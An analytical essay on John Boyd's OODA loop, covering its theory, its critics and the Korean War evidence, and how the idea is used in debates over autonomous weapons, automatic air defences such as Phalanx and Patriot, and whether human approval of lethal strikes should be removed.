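Boyd labelled *decision* "hypothesis" and *action* "test". He had read a lot of philosophy of science, especially Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. A pilot who turns left because he expects his opponent to follow is testing a prediction, and the opponent's next move will confirm or refute it. The result returns through the feedback arrows and may change the pilot's orientation.

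The comparison with science works less well when an action is irreversible. A pilot whose turn fails may get to try another. A captain who fires at an approaching aircraft is also testing a hypothesis, but may learn that it was an airliner only after killing the people on board.

### Acting without an explicit decision

The sketch differs most from other models of decision-making in its arrow from orientation directly to action, which Boyd called implicit guidance and control. A person who understands the situation well enough often acts without weighing options or waiting for an order, much as Klein's fire commanders said they did. Richards, who has edited Boyd's briefings, says that most actions in a fight should happen this way. A person can still decide explicitly in cases that their existing orientation doesn't cover.

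In a group, this works only if people interpret events in much the same way. Boyd thought superiors could safely give subordinates freedom of action once they all shared an outlook, which they acquire by training together and dealing with varied situations. Subordinates then need only a few, short orders. Gettysburg's crew had probably spent too little time with the carrier group to develop such an outlook.

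The other implicit arrow runs from orientation back to observation, because what people believe affects what they look for. Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they had little reason to search for signs that an approaching aircraft was friendly. In Boyd's model, a wrong orientation can therefore lead people to the wrong action and also direct their attention away from the evidence that would correct it.

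### The circle most people draw

The usual picture of the loop is a circle of four steps that appear equally important, and each turn must pass through an explicit decision. Someone who takes this picture literally will try to improve by going round the loop faster, with better sensors, quicker staff work or automation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted roughly this reading in *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996, in which they promised that American forces would gain "OODA-loop dominance".

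Boyd's sketch shows more ways to improve. A crew can skip the explicit decision in cases it has practised. It can also work on its orientation beforehand, so that it has less to figure out when the attack comes, or bring in people with different backgrounds who will notice different things.

Boyd was partly responsible for the circle, though his defenders often treat it as other people's mistake. Richards writes that Boyd never described the loop as a sequence in any of his presentations on strategy, but also that for about twenty years Boyd would informally describe it in briefings very much like the circle, before he came to see the problems with a sequence. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to the slides and the second to what Boyd said while showing them. Even the slides of "Patterns of Conflict" call the loop a "time cycle". Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and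 Lean* acknowledges that the early form looked like the Shewhart/Deming cycle, a standard method of quality control in industry. Critics of the circle are therefore attacking something Boyd taught for most of his career as a theorist, though he later gave it up.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd never defined what it means to operate inside an opponent's loop. He came closest in "Patterns of Conflict", where he restated it as "Observe, orient, decide and act more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". Speed is only one of these three conditions, and all three are meant to make the opponent's orientation wrong and keep it wrong.

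Boyd illustrated this with an example from air combat. An attacker is closing fast on another fighter from behind. The defender turns hard and slows sharply, a manoeuvre Boyd called a buttonhook. The attacker has been flying towards where the target would have been at its old speed, and when he sees that it has slowed, he is going too fast to follow the turn. He flies past, and the defender accelerates again, now behind him. The attacker may have reacted as quickly as any human could, but to a situation that the defender had already changed.

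One such surprise gives the defender a better position, but Boyd hoped that a series of them would also confuse the opponent. If each response the opponent makes turns out to be wrong, he may start to doubt everything he sees, and then overreact to some things and ignore others. An army in this condition stops working as a unit because its parts no longer share a picture of events. Boyd expected it to collapse before most of it was destroyed.

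This explains why Boyd asked for irregularity. A side that always acts at top speed has a rhythm, and an opponent can learn it. Richards relates the idea to two terms Boyd took from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu. *Cheng* is the action the opponent expects, and *ch'i* is the surprise that follows. The expected action may have to be slow, so that the opponent has time to notice it and commit himself. Only the change to *ch'i* has to be fast. Richards adds that insurgents often gain by slowing a war down.

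How much speed matters also depends on the scale of the conflict. In Brown and Osinga's reading, Boyd applied the advice to act more quickly mainly to tactics, as in a dogfight or a single battle. Against a whole state, he was more concerned with breaking alliances, trust and the will to fight, which may take years.

A fast loop with a wrong orientation fails because speed does not correct the error. Suppose the defender in the buttonhook misjudges an attacker who is flying no faster than he is. When the defender brakes and turns, he ends up slow and directly in front of the attacker's guns, and acting faster only puts him there sooner. Even if he notices the mistake, he has lost the speed he would need to try something else. Brown and Osinga describe the same failure over a longer period, in people who respond rapidly but are still surprised every time, having learned nothing from their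 earlier turns through the loop.

The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 was working from a wrong bearing, and acting faster would not have corrected it.

### Is it more than common sense?

Critics have called the loop trivial, since anyone who does anything on purpose has to look, think and act. Boyd was also not the first fighter pilot to divide combat into four steps. Erich Hartmann, the German ace of the Second World War, taught a cycle of seeing, deciding, attacking and breaking away. A biography described it in 1970, several years before Boyd's loop. But Robinson points out that Hartmann's cycle was a way of avoiding dogfights, whereas Boyd's was at first about winning them.

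Frans Osinga, a former Dutch F-16 pilot who wrote the introduction to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, replies that such critics know the loop only as a circle. He thinks Boyd's real subject was how people and organisations adapt while preventing their opponents from adapting, and that the loop summarises this. Osinga admits that much of the advice is already in Sun Tzu, but says that few American officers of the 1970s had read him. This is a fair defence of Boyd as a teacher, but it does less to show that the loop itself tells anyone something new.

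A more serious problem is that some descriptions of the theory make it impossible to refute. Richards writes that anyone who produces confusion, panic and collapse in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however the loop is drawn. On that definition, the winner of any battle that ended in collapse was inside the loser's loop, so no such battle could be evidence against Boyd's theory.

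This objection applies less to the 1995 sketch because parts of it could be shown to be false. The sketch implies that experienced people often act without comparing options, which Klein's interviews support. It also implies that what people already believe changes what they notice, which psychologists can test.

### War as a duel of cycles

Jim Storr, a British officer, objected that armies do not operate in cycles. Richards quotes his calculation that a division, which has many thousands of soldiers, apparently needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so its loop would last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr's explanation was that they observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions only occasionally. He concluded that there is no OODA loop and that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is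 "deeply flawed".

Richards accepts the objection to the circle but answers, correctly, that Boyd's sketch is different. Storr's description of continuous activity with occasional decisions would fit the sketch quite well. Osinga answers that Boyd knew an army contains many loops at once. A small unit goes through its loop quickly, while the headquarters above it works more slowly on a larger plan, and the fast loops have to fit within the slow ones.

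These two replies are hard to reconcile. Osinga keeps the idea, which Storr denies, that each level has a cycle of a certain length. Richards gives up the fixed cycle. His answer is the stronger one, but if observing, orienting and acting all go on continuously, nobody can time a loop, and "a faster loop" loses its literal meaning. Being inside an opponent's loop then means that events change faster than the opponent can understand them, which is a sensible idea but much harder to measure than a time in seconds.

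Storr also doubted that anyone could draw conclusions about commanding armies from the design of aircraft, and another critic, James Hasik, described Boyd's borrowings from physics and mathematics as pseudoscience. Boyd claimed support from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. Osinga answers that several eminent scientists and economists of the time carried ideas between fields in the same way. But that precedent doesn't make a theorem about arithmetic proof of anything about battle, so Boyd's argument has to rest on evidence about people and the history of war.

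### The evidence from Korea

The best-known historical evidence is the ten-to-one kill ratio in Korea, but that figure was too high. Boyd gave it as 11 to 1 in 1978. Robinson, an officer in the Australian Army's history unit, accepted the official figure in his own book on Boyd but later withdrew it. He surveys histories that have since lowered the ratio to 8.2, to 5.8 and, in the lowest estimate, to between 1.1 and 1.5. The official count included MiGs that pilots had filmed being hit but had not seen go down, and left out Sabres that got home too badly damaged to fly again.

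Many of the real losses also had little to do with either pilot's OODA loop. Some MiGs went into a spin at very high speed because of a design flaw, and Sabre pilots received credit for some of these without firing. American pilots shot down others as they took off or landed. Soviet pilots had orders not to pursue Sabres over the sea, which let damaged ones escape. And the MiGs' main task was to stop bombers, so their pilots often had good reason to avoid the Sabres.

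Robinson's survey cites an estimate by the historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson that Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each loss against two elite Soviet divisions, but about 9 against all other opponents. The MiG-15 had the same poorer view and heavier controls whoever flew it, so Boyd's explanation can't account for most of this sixfold difference. The pilots' skill and experience probably explain much more of it.

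That result counts against the explanation Boyd gave in the 1970s, which relied on the canopy and the controls. It fits his later model better, because that model includes previous experience in orientation. But the later model could also have accommodated the opposite result, so this one gives it little support. Robinson thinks the loop does not explain the air war over Korea, but notes that many fighter pilots still find it a useful tool.

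Boyd's other historical cases are open to a different doubt. Osinga concedes that Boyd relied on secondary sources and picked examples that fitted patterns he had already seen in air combat. Richards instead cites Stephen Biddle's study of wars since 1900, in which the larger force won only about 60 per cent of the time and the side with better technology about half the time. Something else must decide many wars. It could be orientation, but Biddle's figures are equally consistent with better training, better generals or luck.

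## How the OODA loop is used in the debate on autonomous weapons

Boyd's loop has become common vocabulary in the debate on autonomous weapons, whatever its standing as a theory of war. Lawyers and engineers use it to classify machines by the steps they perform. Military planners treat it as a race and want to automate it so that their side wins. Critics of automation argue that orientation is the step machines can't take over. Classifying machines by steps relies very little on Boyd's theory. The other two uses depend on it, and the race depends mostly on the early version of the theory.

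### Sorting machines by the steps they perform

During the public controversy over armed drones in the United States, Marra and McNeil (2013) argued in *Understanding “the Loop”* that the debate about humans "in" or "out of" the loop was too vague to be useful. They proposed asking how much help a machine needs from people at each of Boyd's four steps. In their example, a robot called Hal meets a boulder on a road. Hal has to sense the boulder, work out what it is and whether the ground to the side is clear, choose a way round, and drive there. A robot with good cameras and poor software might manage the first step alone and need a person for the rest.

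They then rate the machine on three attributes. *Independence* is how rarely an operator has to step in. *Adaptability* is how well the machine copes with surroundings its programmers did not foresee. *Discretion*, which they also call assertiveness, is how far it can change its plan to complete the mission. Suppose Hal normally considers only moves with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An assertive Hal lowers its threshold and jumps, while an unassertive one stops and calls for help. A machine that scores high on all three attributes is autonomous, and one that scores low is merely automated, with no sharp line between them.

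Phalanx in automatic mode is very independent, but it has low adaptability and almost no discretion. Once a sailor has chosen the mode, it needs nobody until the magazine is empty. It adapts poorly because it has only a few measurements, such as speed and heading, to tell a missile from anything else. It can choose which target to engage next, but it can't relax its criteria when nothing meets them, and no navy would want it to. Under Marra and McNeil's scheme, Phalanx is therefore highly automated but well short of autonomous. The same gun is autonomous under the US Defense Department's directive, which defines autonomy by whether a weapon can select and engage targets unaided.

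The directive's test is more useful to anyone concerned about mistaken attacks. By Marra and McNeil's attributes, a crude weapon that fires at whatever meets a few conditions is less autonomous than a more sophisticated one that might recognise an unusual case and hold its fire. A landmine, for example, would score close to zero on both adaptability and discretion.

Marra and McNeil also use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of how people and computers divide a decision. Fast defensive weapons mostly fall in the middle of the scale.

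| Sheridan's level | What the computer does | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Phalanx, manual |
| 5 | Carries out the action if a person approves | Patriot, semi-automatic |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | Patriot, automatic; Phalanx, automatic, against a slow aircraft |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Trophy; in practice Phalanx, automatic, against a fast missile |

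The same gun in the same mode can therefore be at Level 6 or Level 7, depending on how fast the target is closing. Marra and McNeil suggest that a law could forbid any machine to shoot at a level higher than 5. A person would then have to approve each missile fired by a drone hunting a suspect. The law would also ban the automatic mode of Phalanx on ships, and it would ban Trophy altogether, because nobody can approve a shot in a third of a second. Marra and McNeil acknowledge that some defensive weapons have to react before a human can give a command, but the rule they sketch has no exception for these weapons.

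Another of their proposals has the same difficulty. A rule could keep a machine at the observing step for longer when the scene is complicated, for instance when children may be present. Ten extra seconds would make little difference to a drone that can circle for a day, but would use up nearly half of the 21.5-second decision window for the example ship facing the faster missile.

Weapons can be sorted by function without using Boyd's loop. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mention the loop as one way to divide up what a weapon does, then use a more detailed military list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They argue that no single definition of an autonomous weapon can serve every purpose. The Pentagon's is so broad that it covers missile interceptors and landmines. Some narrower definitions require a weapon to change its own internal rules as it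 operates. Lundgren and Wood think using such a weapon would be illegal because nobody could test it properly beforehand, so starting a debate from such a definition settles in advance whether using autonomous weapons is legal.

One proposal starts with a broad definition. An autonomous weapon is a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly and someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A regulator or an engineer can then add how autonomous it is, in which functions, and whether its designers meant it to attack people or objects. Because the definition assumes that the weapon works properly, a weapon that breaks down still falls under the rules.

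In automatic mode, Phalanx would be an anti-object weapon with high autonomy in all six functions, and in manual mode it would have high autonomy in every function except engaging. This description is more informative than "on the loop", and it identifies the function that a rule would have to restrict. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons designed only against objects need less regulation, though they accept that such weapons can kill the crew of whatever they hit. The 2003 Tornado case is a reason for caution, because Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile, which carries no crew.

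### Does a fire-control computer orient?

Marra and McNeil define orienting as turning observations into conclusions about the world, which is less demanding than what Boyd meant by it. Phalanx's computer orients in their sense, since it turns radar echoes into a track, then classifies the track as a threat and assigns it a priority.

The computer clearly has new information, one of Boyd's five elements of orientation. The thresholds that engineers chose for it are a rough equivalent of experience and tradition, since they reflect what the navy knew about missiles when the software was written. The computer lacks what Boyd called analyses and synthesis, the ability to take existing ideas apart and form a new one. A sailor can start to suspect that a track classified as a missile, on the approach path to a carrier, is a jet coming home. The computer can compare the track with its criteria,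 but it can't work out that the criteria are wrong in this case.

The feedback is also different. Boyd described action as the test of a hypothesis, but when Phalanx corrects its aim, it tests only a hypothesis about where the shells will go. If the target is a friendly jet, a hit confirms the aim but doesn't reveal the mistake.

The engineers who write the criteria and the officers who choose the mode therefore do most of the orienting, in Boyd's sense, before the engagement. When Patriot misclassified the Tornado, the computer was applying criteria that people had drawn too broadly, so a faster computer would have made the same mistake.

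Lundgren and Wood reach a similar view from moral philosophy. They hold that machines, so far, only execute processes, while people make choices. If that is right, "decide" is as figurative as "orient" when applied to a gun. Engineers can harmlessly label parts of a system with both words, as long as nobody concludes that the computer does what a person does at that step. Sheridan's four stages, which Marra and McNeil compare with Boyd's, have more technical names, which avoid the problem: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

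### The loop as a race

The idea that the faster side wins appeared in military manuals before drones led people to use it as an argument for automation. Marra and McNeil cite a 1997 Marine Corps manual for the claim that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle.

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that unmanned aircraft would "rapidly compress" the OODA loop, and that aircraft able to perceive a situation and act with little human input would greatly shorten decision time. The Air Force wanted this partly because adversaries were also seeking automation. The plan called the shortened loop a "Perceive-Act line", which leaves out orientation and decision, the middle two steps of Boyd's loop. It did not propose removing people entirely, and left the level of human input to policy,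 law and doctrine.

In 2017 the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* published "On Hyperwar", by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company. The article uses "hyperwar" to mean conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes almost no time. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, carry out and adapt the mission. Husain's company stood to gain from such a future, which is a reason to treat the article as advocacy as well as prediction.

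The American and Chinese armed forces have since adopted the goal. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, describes a Pentagon report on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors and command systems across all domains of war and achieve a faster decision cycle than the adversary's. He also describes a prediction in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that AI will automate the loop for the command of autonomous weapons. The hope, voiced in 2025, that Golden Dome will need far fewer people to close the loop is part of the same ambition. Lamb's 2026 warning about firing by mistake applies to this ambition.

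Deciding quickly helps a ship under attack. If eight of the faster missiles are approaching, a captain who needs nine seconds for each decision has time to respond to only two. A computer that needed one second for each could commit a weapon to all eight, provided the ship had enough launchers. But if one of the eight tracks were a friendly aircraft, the computer might commit a weapon to that one too.

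This gain comes from having a deadline, and simple arithmetic explains it without Boyd's theory. His theory describes what happens to an opponent who keeps finding that events have overtaken him. A missile in flight has no one on board who could panic or lose trust in allies, and it arrives at the same moment however fast the defender's cycle is. Boyd would want to confuse the people who launched it, but by then they have made their decision.

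Boyd also recommended irregularity, which an automatic weapon with fixed criteria lacks. An enemy who learned what makes a Phalanx fire could send cheap decoys that meet its criteria until the magazine was empty. Johnson similarly worries that opponents can look for situations that a machine-learning system's training did not cover. Human crews have habits too, but a crew that notices the trick can change its response during the attack.

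Speed at one level can also cause trouble at another. Johnson quotes Boyd's warning that the faster rhythm of lower levels "must work within the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels". The loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003 is an example of what happens when it doesn't. An order to ready the launchers turned out to be an order to fire, and the battery in effect completed its OODA loop faster than its own headquarters could.

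Advocates of the race for speed can fairly quote Boyd's early work. His later model supports a more limited claim, that speed helps a side whose understanding of the situation is at least as good as its opponent's. It does not support the claim that a shorter cycle brings victory, particularly if the cycle is shorter because the people who might notice a mistake have been removed. Fear of a faster enemy may still push a state to automate, but that is an argument about competition and does not depend on Boyd's loop.

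### Orientation as the part that needs people

Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, uses the same loop to argue against automation. He goes further than most critics, arguing that AI can't even reliably assist human judgement about the strategic environment, and that confining it to tactical tasks will do little to contain its effects. His argument has five premises.

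1. Orientation shapes the rest of the loop. Without an understanding of the context, an observation means little.
2. War is non-linear, so small causes can have very large effects, and the enemy reacts and changes the rules. Past wars are a poor guide to the next one.
3. Machine learning predicts from past data. Its predictions get worse where data are scarce or biased, or where an enemy has planted them. For nuclear war there are almost no real data, only simulations.
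4. People can cope with situations they have never met, because they can reason towards the best explanation, reflect on their own thinking and draw on experience.
5. Tactical decisions have strategic consequences, and people under pressure tend to defer to machines. A rule that machines only predict while people judge will therefore break down in practice.

The first four premises lead to the conclusion that orientation needs people. The fifth extends this to the whole chain of command, down to junior officers.

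The fourth premise is the weakest. Johnson admits that human intuition produces biases and blind spots, and claims only that people have "a sporting chance" in the chaos of war. But Klein and Kahneman thought reliable intuition requires regular situations and practice with feedback. The novel, chaotic situations for which Johnson wants human judgement lack both, so even if machines fail in them, people may too.

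Johnson's best example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Johnson overstates the warning by calling it a launch directive, since Petrov's task was to assess the alarm and report it to his superiors. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would hardly have begun with five missiles. This is orientation in Boyd's sense, because Petrov used knowledge of war that was not built into the warning system. But it is a single case, and Petrov had minutes to think rather than seconds.

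The fifth premise has better support from the record of air defence. A captain and a missile operator made the tactical decisions that destroyed Iran Air 655 and Flight 752, and their governments dealt with the consequences for years. Johnson adds the AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that a system that selects what a decision-maker sees has power over the decision, even if a human makes it. Much the same is true for a crew that sees only the symbols a computer puts on a screen.

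Even if all of this is true, it may have little bearing on a ship's gun firing at a missile a few seconds away. Johnson himself says that automation is generally an asset when information is good and the required judgement is precise and fairly predictable. A sea-skimming missile over open water, in wartime, with no friendly aircraft nearby, fits that description, because culture and experience add little to the judgement once the track is certain.

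This is a good reply for that engagement, but somebody has to know that the engagement is of that kind. Gettysburg's crew thought they were facing anti-ship missiles, and knowing that two aircraft had not yet landed would have saved the jet. On Stark and Hanit, an officer needed to recognise that an attack was possible and switch the gun on. In both kinds of failure, the crew lacked the necessary orientation in the minutes or hours before the shot. The reply therefore limits when Johnson's argument applies, but most of it still applies to the period in which a crew chooses the mode and sets the engagement envelope.

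Another reply is that the technology has changed. Johnson published in July 2022, limited his argument to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks, and described the algorithms as static, predefined and isolated. General-purpose models of 2026 don't fit that description well. They can read a flight schedule, an intelligence report and a log of radar tracks together, and set out competing explanations for a track. This is at least part of what Boyd meant by analyses and synthesis. Lundgren and Wood already discuss agents built on language models that could choose people online and write tailored messages to each, with no further human input. Johnson did allow that a future AI as general as human intelligence could complete the entire loop by itself, though he doubted that it would give much weight to the ethical limits people place on war.

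The newer systems undermine the claim that machines can't interpret a situation at all. They do much less to address Johnson's worry about bad data, because a model that reads a planted report may draw a wrong but persuasive conclusion from it. Good performance on documents is also weak evidence of how well a model would perform when the radar is jammed and an enemy is trying to deceive it. A model that writes out its reasoning may need longer than the veto window allows. It would probably be more useful in the hour before an attack than in the last six seconds. For example, it could point out beforehand that two jets on the flight schedule have not landed.

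### Two loops with one name

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, not from Boyd. In the weapons debate, the phrase refers to who approves a shot, while Boyd's loop describes how people in a conflict understand what is happening and respond to it.

Marra and McNeil explicitly equate the two loops, writing that when commentators debate whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about". But the labels that Human Rights Watch popularised in 2012 depend on who commands the use of force and who can override it, not on orientation. The mistake is easy to make because military writers use both expressions side by side. In the plan where it promised to compress the OODA loop, the U.S. Air Force also predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Marra and McNeil quote this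 prediction. Allen and Husain combine the two ideas in a single phrase in their definition of hyperwar.

The captain of USS Vincennes was in the loop in the usual sense, since the ship fired on his order, but in Boyd's terms he failed at orientation because he mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Officers on an Aegis ship can instead write a doctrine statement and let the computer act on it. They are then out of the loop for any shot that nobody has time to stop, but their understanding of the situation still determines what the ship fires at.

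Marra and McNeil misdescribe the Vincennes case when they write that the operators had a veto and allowed the machine to shoot. The captain ordered the shot, after his crew had misread correct data. A stronger human veto would be the obvious remedy if the machine had been about to fire by itself. But a human made the decision, so the remedy had to be a better understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

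"Loop" means Boyd's cycle in "OODA loop" and the approval of a shot in "human in the loop". Using the same word for both also makes it seem, wrongly, that the human has to come out of the loop because the OODA loop has to get shorter. A crew can shorten its cycle in other ways, such as with clearer displays or with rehearsed responses like those in the Red Sea. Removing the approval saves only the time that the approval takes, because the interceptor's flight time and the equipment delays stay the same.

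## The argument that speed requires removing the human

Some officers and officials think the time human approval takes is reason enough to do without it, at least against the fastest attacks. Their argument has four steps.

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can judge them.
2. A force that waits for a person will therefore lose engagements that an automatic weapon would win.
3. Opponents will automate their weapons whatever anyone else does.
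4. So armed forces must take the human out of the decision to fire, first in defence and then elsewhere.

The first premise is true of only some attacks. The second includes the delay a person adds but leaves out whatever the person contributes, and the third is a prediction about other people. Even if all three were true, they would not fully support the conclusion.

### Who holds each premise

Hardly anyone disputes that automatic air defences react faster than a human operator. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, states this in a research note and cites an estimate that 89 countries use such systems. According to an opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets them select and engage targets under human supervision when defence is time-critical, such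 as during a saturation attack on a ship.

Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, from 2026, argues for the second premise. Its author says that as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however fast the software becomes. In the defence of computer networks, the author writes, human review can be "the step that ensures we lose". The author is more cautious about lethal weapons, and concedes that nobody yet has good enough evidence to trust most autonomous systems.

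Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister at the time, relied on the third premise in late May 2026. In the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, he said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He insisted this was consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets.

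Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records. The new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). But later official statements have been more cautious than Carns was. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, told Parliament that people must remain involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets. The head of the Royal Air Force wrote that technology should support human judgement and not replace responsibility, according to TVN24's *Szef RAF*.

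American officials have been less explicit in public. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that the United States is also pushing for fully autonomous weapons. The only American officer it quotes, a senior figure in special operations, warned that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend.

The most complete version of the argument is in *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper that a US Air Force major wrote at the Naval War College. Heins expects an opponent to automate killing to act faster than American forces can respond, which would leave the United States with "no choice" but to follow. He would begin with defensive weapons because leaders and voters seem to accept automatic ones, and because they would be a way to develop and test the technology needed for attack.

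### Approval and veto

The argument's premises are about delay, so at most they show that a weapon should not wait for approval. They don't rule out letting a person stop it, because a veto need not delay the shot. Having an override does not slow Phalanx in automatic mode, even when the target is too fast for anyone to use the override.

Heins has a separate reason for giving up the veto. A person can stop a distant drone only over a radio link, which an enemy can jam, hijack or use to find the drone. He would accept an antenna that receives an abort code, but not a requirement for constant supervision. This is a serious point about drones over enemy territory, but it doesn't apply to a ship's gun, whose operator is on board. It also doesn't depend on speed, since it holds equally for slow and fast drones.

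### When automatic fire does better

Waiting for approval and firing automatically lead to different mistakes. If the weapon waits, the approval may come too late to stop a real attack. If it doesn't wait, nobody catches the cases in which the machine has picked out something harmless. Suppose that both losses are equally bad. Automatic fire is then better when:

(chance the target is hostile) × (chance approval comes too late) > (chance it is not hostile) × (chance the human catches the error)

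Suppose approval comes too late 30 per cent of the time and the human catches half of the machine's errors.

| Targets that are hostile | Loss from waiting | Loss from not waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | Automatic fire |
| 62.5% | 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.1875 | 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875 | Equal |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | Approval |

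The person is equally slow in every row, and only the mix of targets differs. A warship under missile attack far from any air route probably faces a mix close to the one in the top row. A battery whose radar mostly shows friendly jets coming home may face a mix close to the one in the bottom row.

The relevant share is that of hostile targets among those the machine would fire at, not among everything in the sky. Suppose that ten missiles and a thousand harmless aircraft pass through a battery's airspace, and that the computer recognises all ten missiles. If it also mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, ten of its eleven targets are hostile, and automatic fire is better. If it mistakes one in a hundred, only half of its twenty targets are hostile, and requiring human approval is better. Better identification can therefore strengthen the case for automation as much as a faster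 threat does.

Nine of Patriot's eleven targets in 2003, or about 82 per cent, were hostile, which gives a rough real figure. With the same assumptions about lateness and caught errors, automatic fire is the better choice only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 2.7 times as bad as letting a missile through.

The two losses are seldom equal. The shoot-down of Iran Air 655 killed nearly eight times as many people as the attack on USS Stark. If those were the two possible losses, automatic fire would be better only when more than about 93 per cent of targets were hostile, rather than 62.5 per cent. The formula also leaves out cases where the human refuses to fire at a real missile. If the human wrongly rejected one in ten of the hostile targets judged in time, the loss from waiting in the top row would rise from 0.285 to about 0.35. This would strengthen the case for automatic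 fire in that row but would not reverse the result in the bottom row.

Speed also changes the result, because a faster threat makes late approvals more common and leaves less time to catch errors. Suppose that approval now comes too late 90 per cent of the time, that the human catches only one error in ten, and that shooting at a harmless target is as bad as letting an attack through. Automatic fire then beats approval even when just 20 per cent of the targets are hostile, because for every hundred targets it stops 18 attacks that approval would miss and shoots at only 8 harmless targets that the human would have spared. But it would shoot at 80 harmless targets in total, while a weapon that stayed switched off would let 20 attacks through. Switching the weapon off is therefore the best of the three choices, even though automatic fire is better than approval.

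### Inherent and induced shortage of time

The formula treats the chance of a late approval as fixed, although armed forces often have some influence over it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time, in which events outside the organisation's control set the deadline, from an induced one, in which commanders press people to keep up with a machine.

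A supersonic missile coming over the horizon is a clear case of an inherent shortage of time, because the defender cannot delay it. But radar aircraft and extra interceptors in orbit both give the defender more time to decide, so if a government declines to pay for them, part of the shortage results from its budget choices.

Amoroso and colleagues' main example of inherent shortage is nuclear warning. A nuclear missile typically reaches its target in less than thirty minutes. Some planners hope that AI will recognise a launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system will occasionally raise a false alarm, and that the consequences would be so grave that people would have to check every alarm. Checking may use up all the time the system saved, especially when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

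That is possible, but they estimate neither the time the system would save nor the time the extra checking would take. If the system saved four minutes and the extra checking took two, leaders would still gain two. People also have to check the alarms of existing warning systems, as Petrov did in 1983, so only the checking that AI adds should be subtracted from the time it saves.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

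The clearest reported case of induced shortage comes from Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues summarise accounts by anonymous Israeli sources, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, of how the army used software to generate targets. One source said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that the work resembled a factory, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, before giving approval. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

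The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and has said that analysts examine each target independently. Whether to believe the disputed account therefore depends on how far one trusts sources whom outsiders can't question. If it is accurate, Amoroso and colleagues are right that the pressure came from the chain of command, since no incoming weapon required a decision within twenty seconds.

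The army could have removed such a deadline. Spending an hour on each of 100 targets a day would take thirteen people working eight-hour shifts. The figure of 100 a day does not come from the reporting on Lavender, whose lists may have been much longer. If they were, the army could have assigned more reviewers or approved fewer strikes.

The hostile-share formula can favour automation here because, with errors in 10 per cent of cases, 90 per cent of the targets are "hostile" by the system's own standard. But approval seldom comes too late when the target is a person at home and the attacker chooses the hour. If it came too late 2 per cent of the time and a careful reviewer caught half of the errors, approval would be better, since it would prevent mistaken strikes in 5 per cent of cases and miss hostile targets in 1.8 per cent. If a twenty-second look caught only 5 per cent of the errors,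 approval would prevent mistaken strikes in just 0.5 per cent of cases, and automation would appear better. Commanders who rush a review until it catches almost nothing create an argument for abolishing it. The formula also treats a mistaken strike and a missed target as equal losses, which is hard to defend when a strike on a home may also kill the target's family and neighbours.

The second Cipher Brief piece uses the same reports to argue that hurried human review is worse than either alternative, because it slows the attack without making it safer. The piece says commanders have two honest options. They can slow or narrow the system until people can really check its output, or they can admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls to match. The first option is possible in a bombing campaign, but usually not on a ship with a missile a few seconds away.

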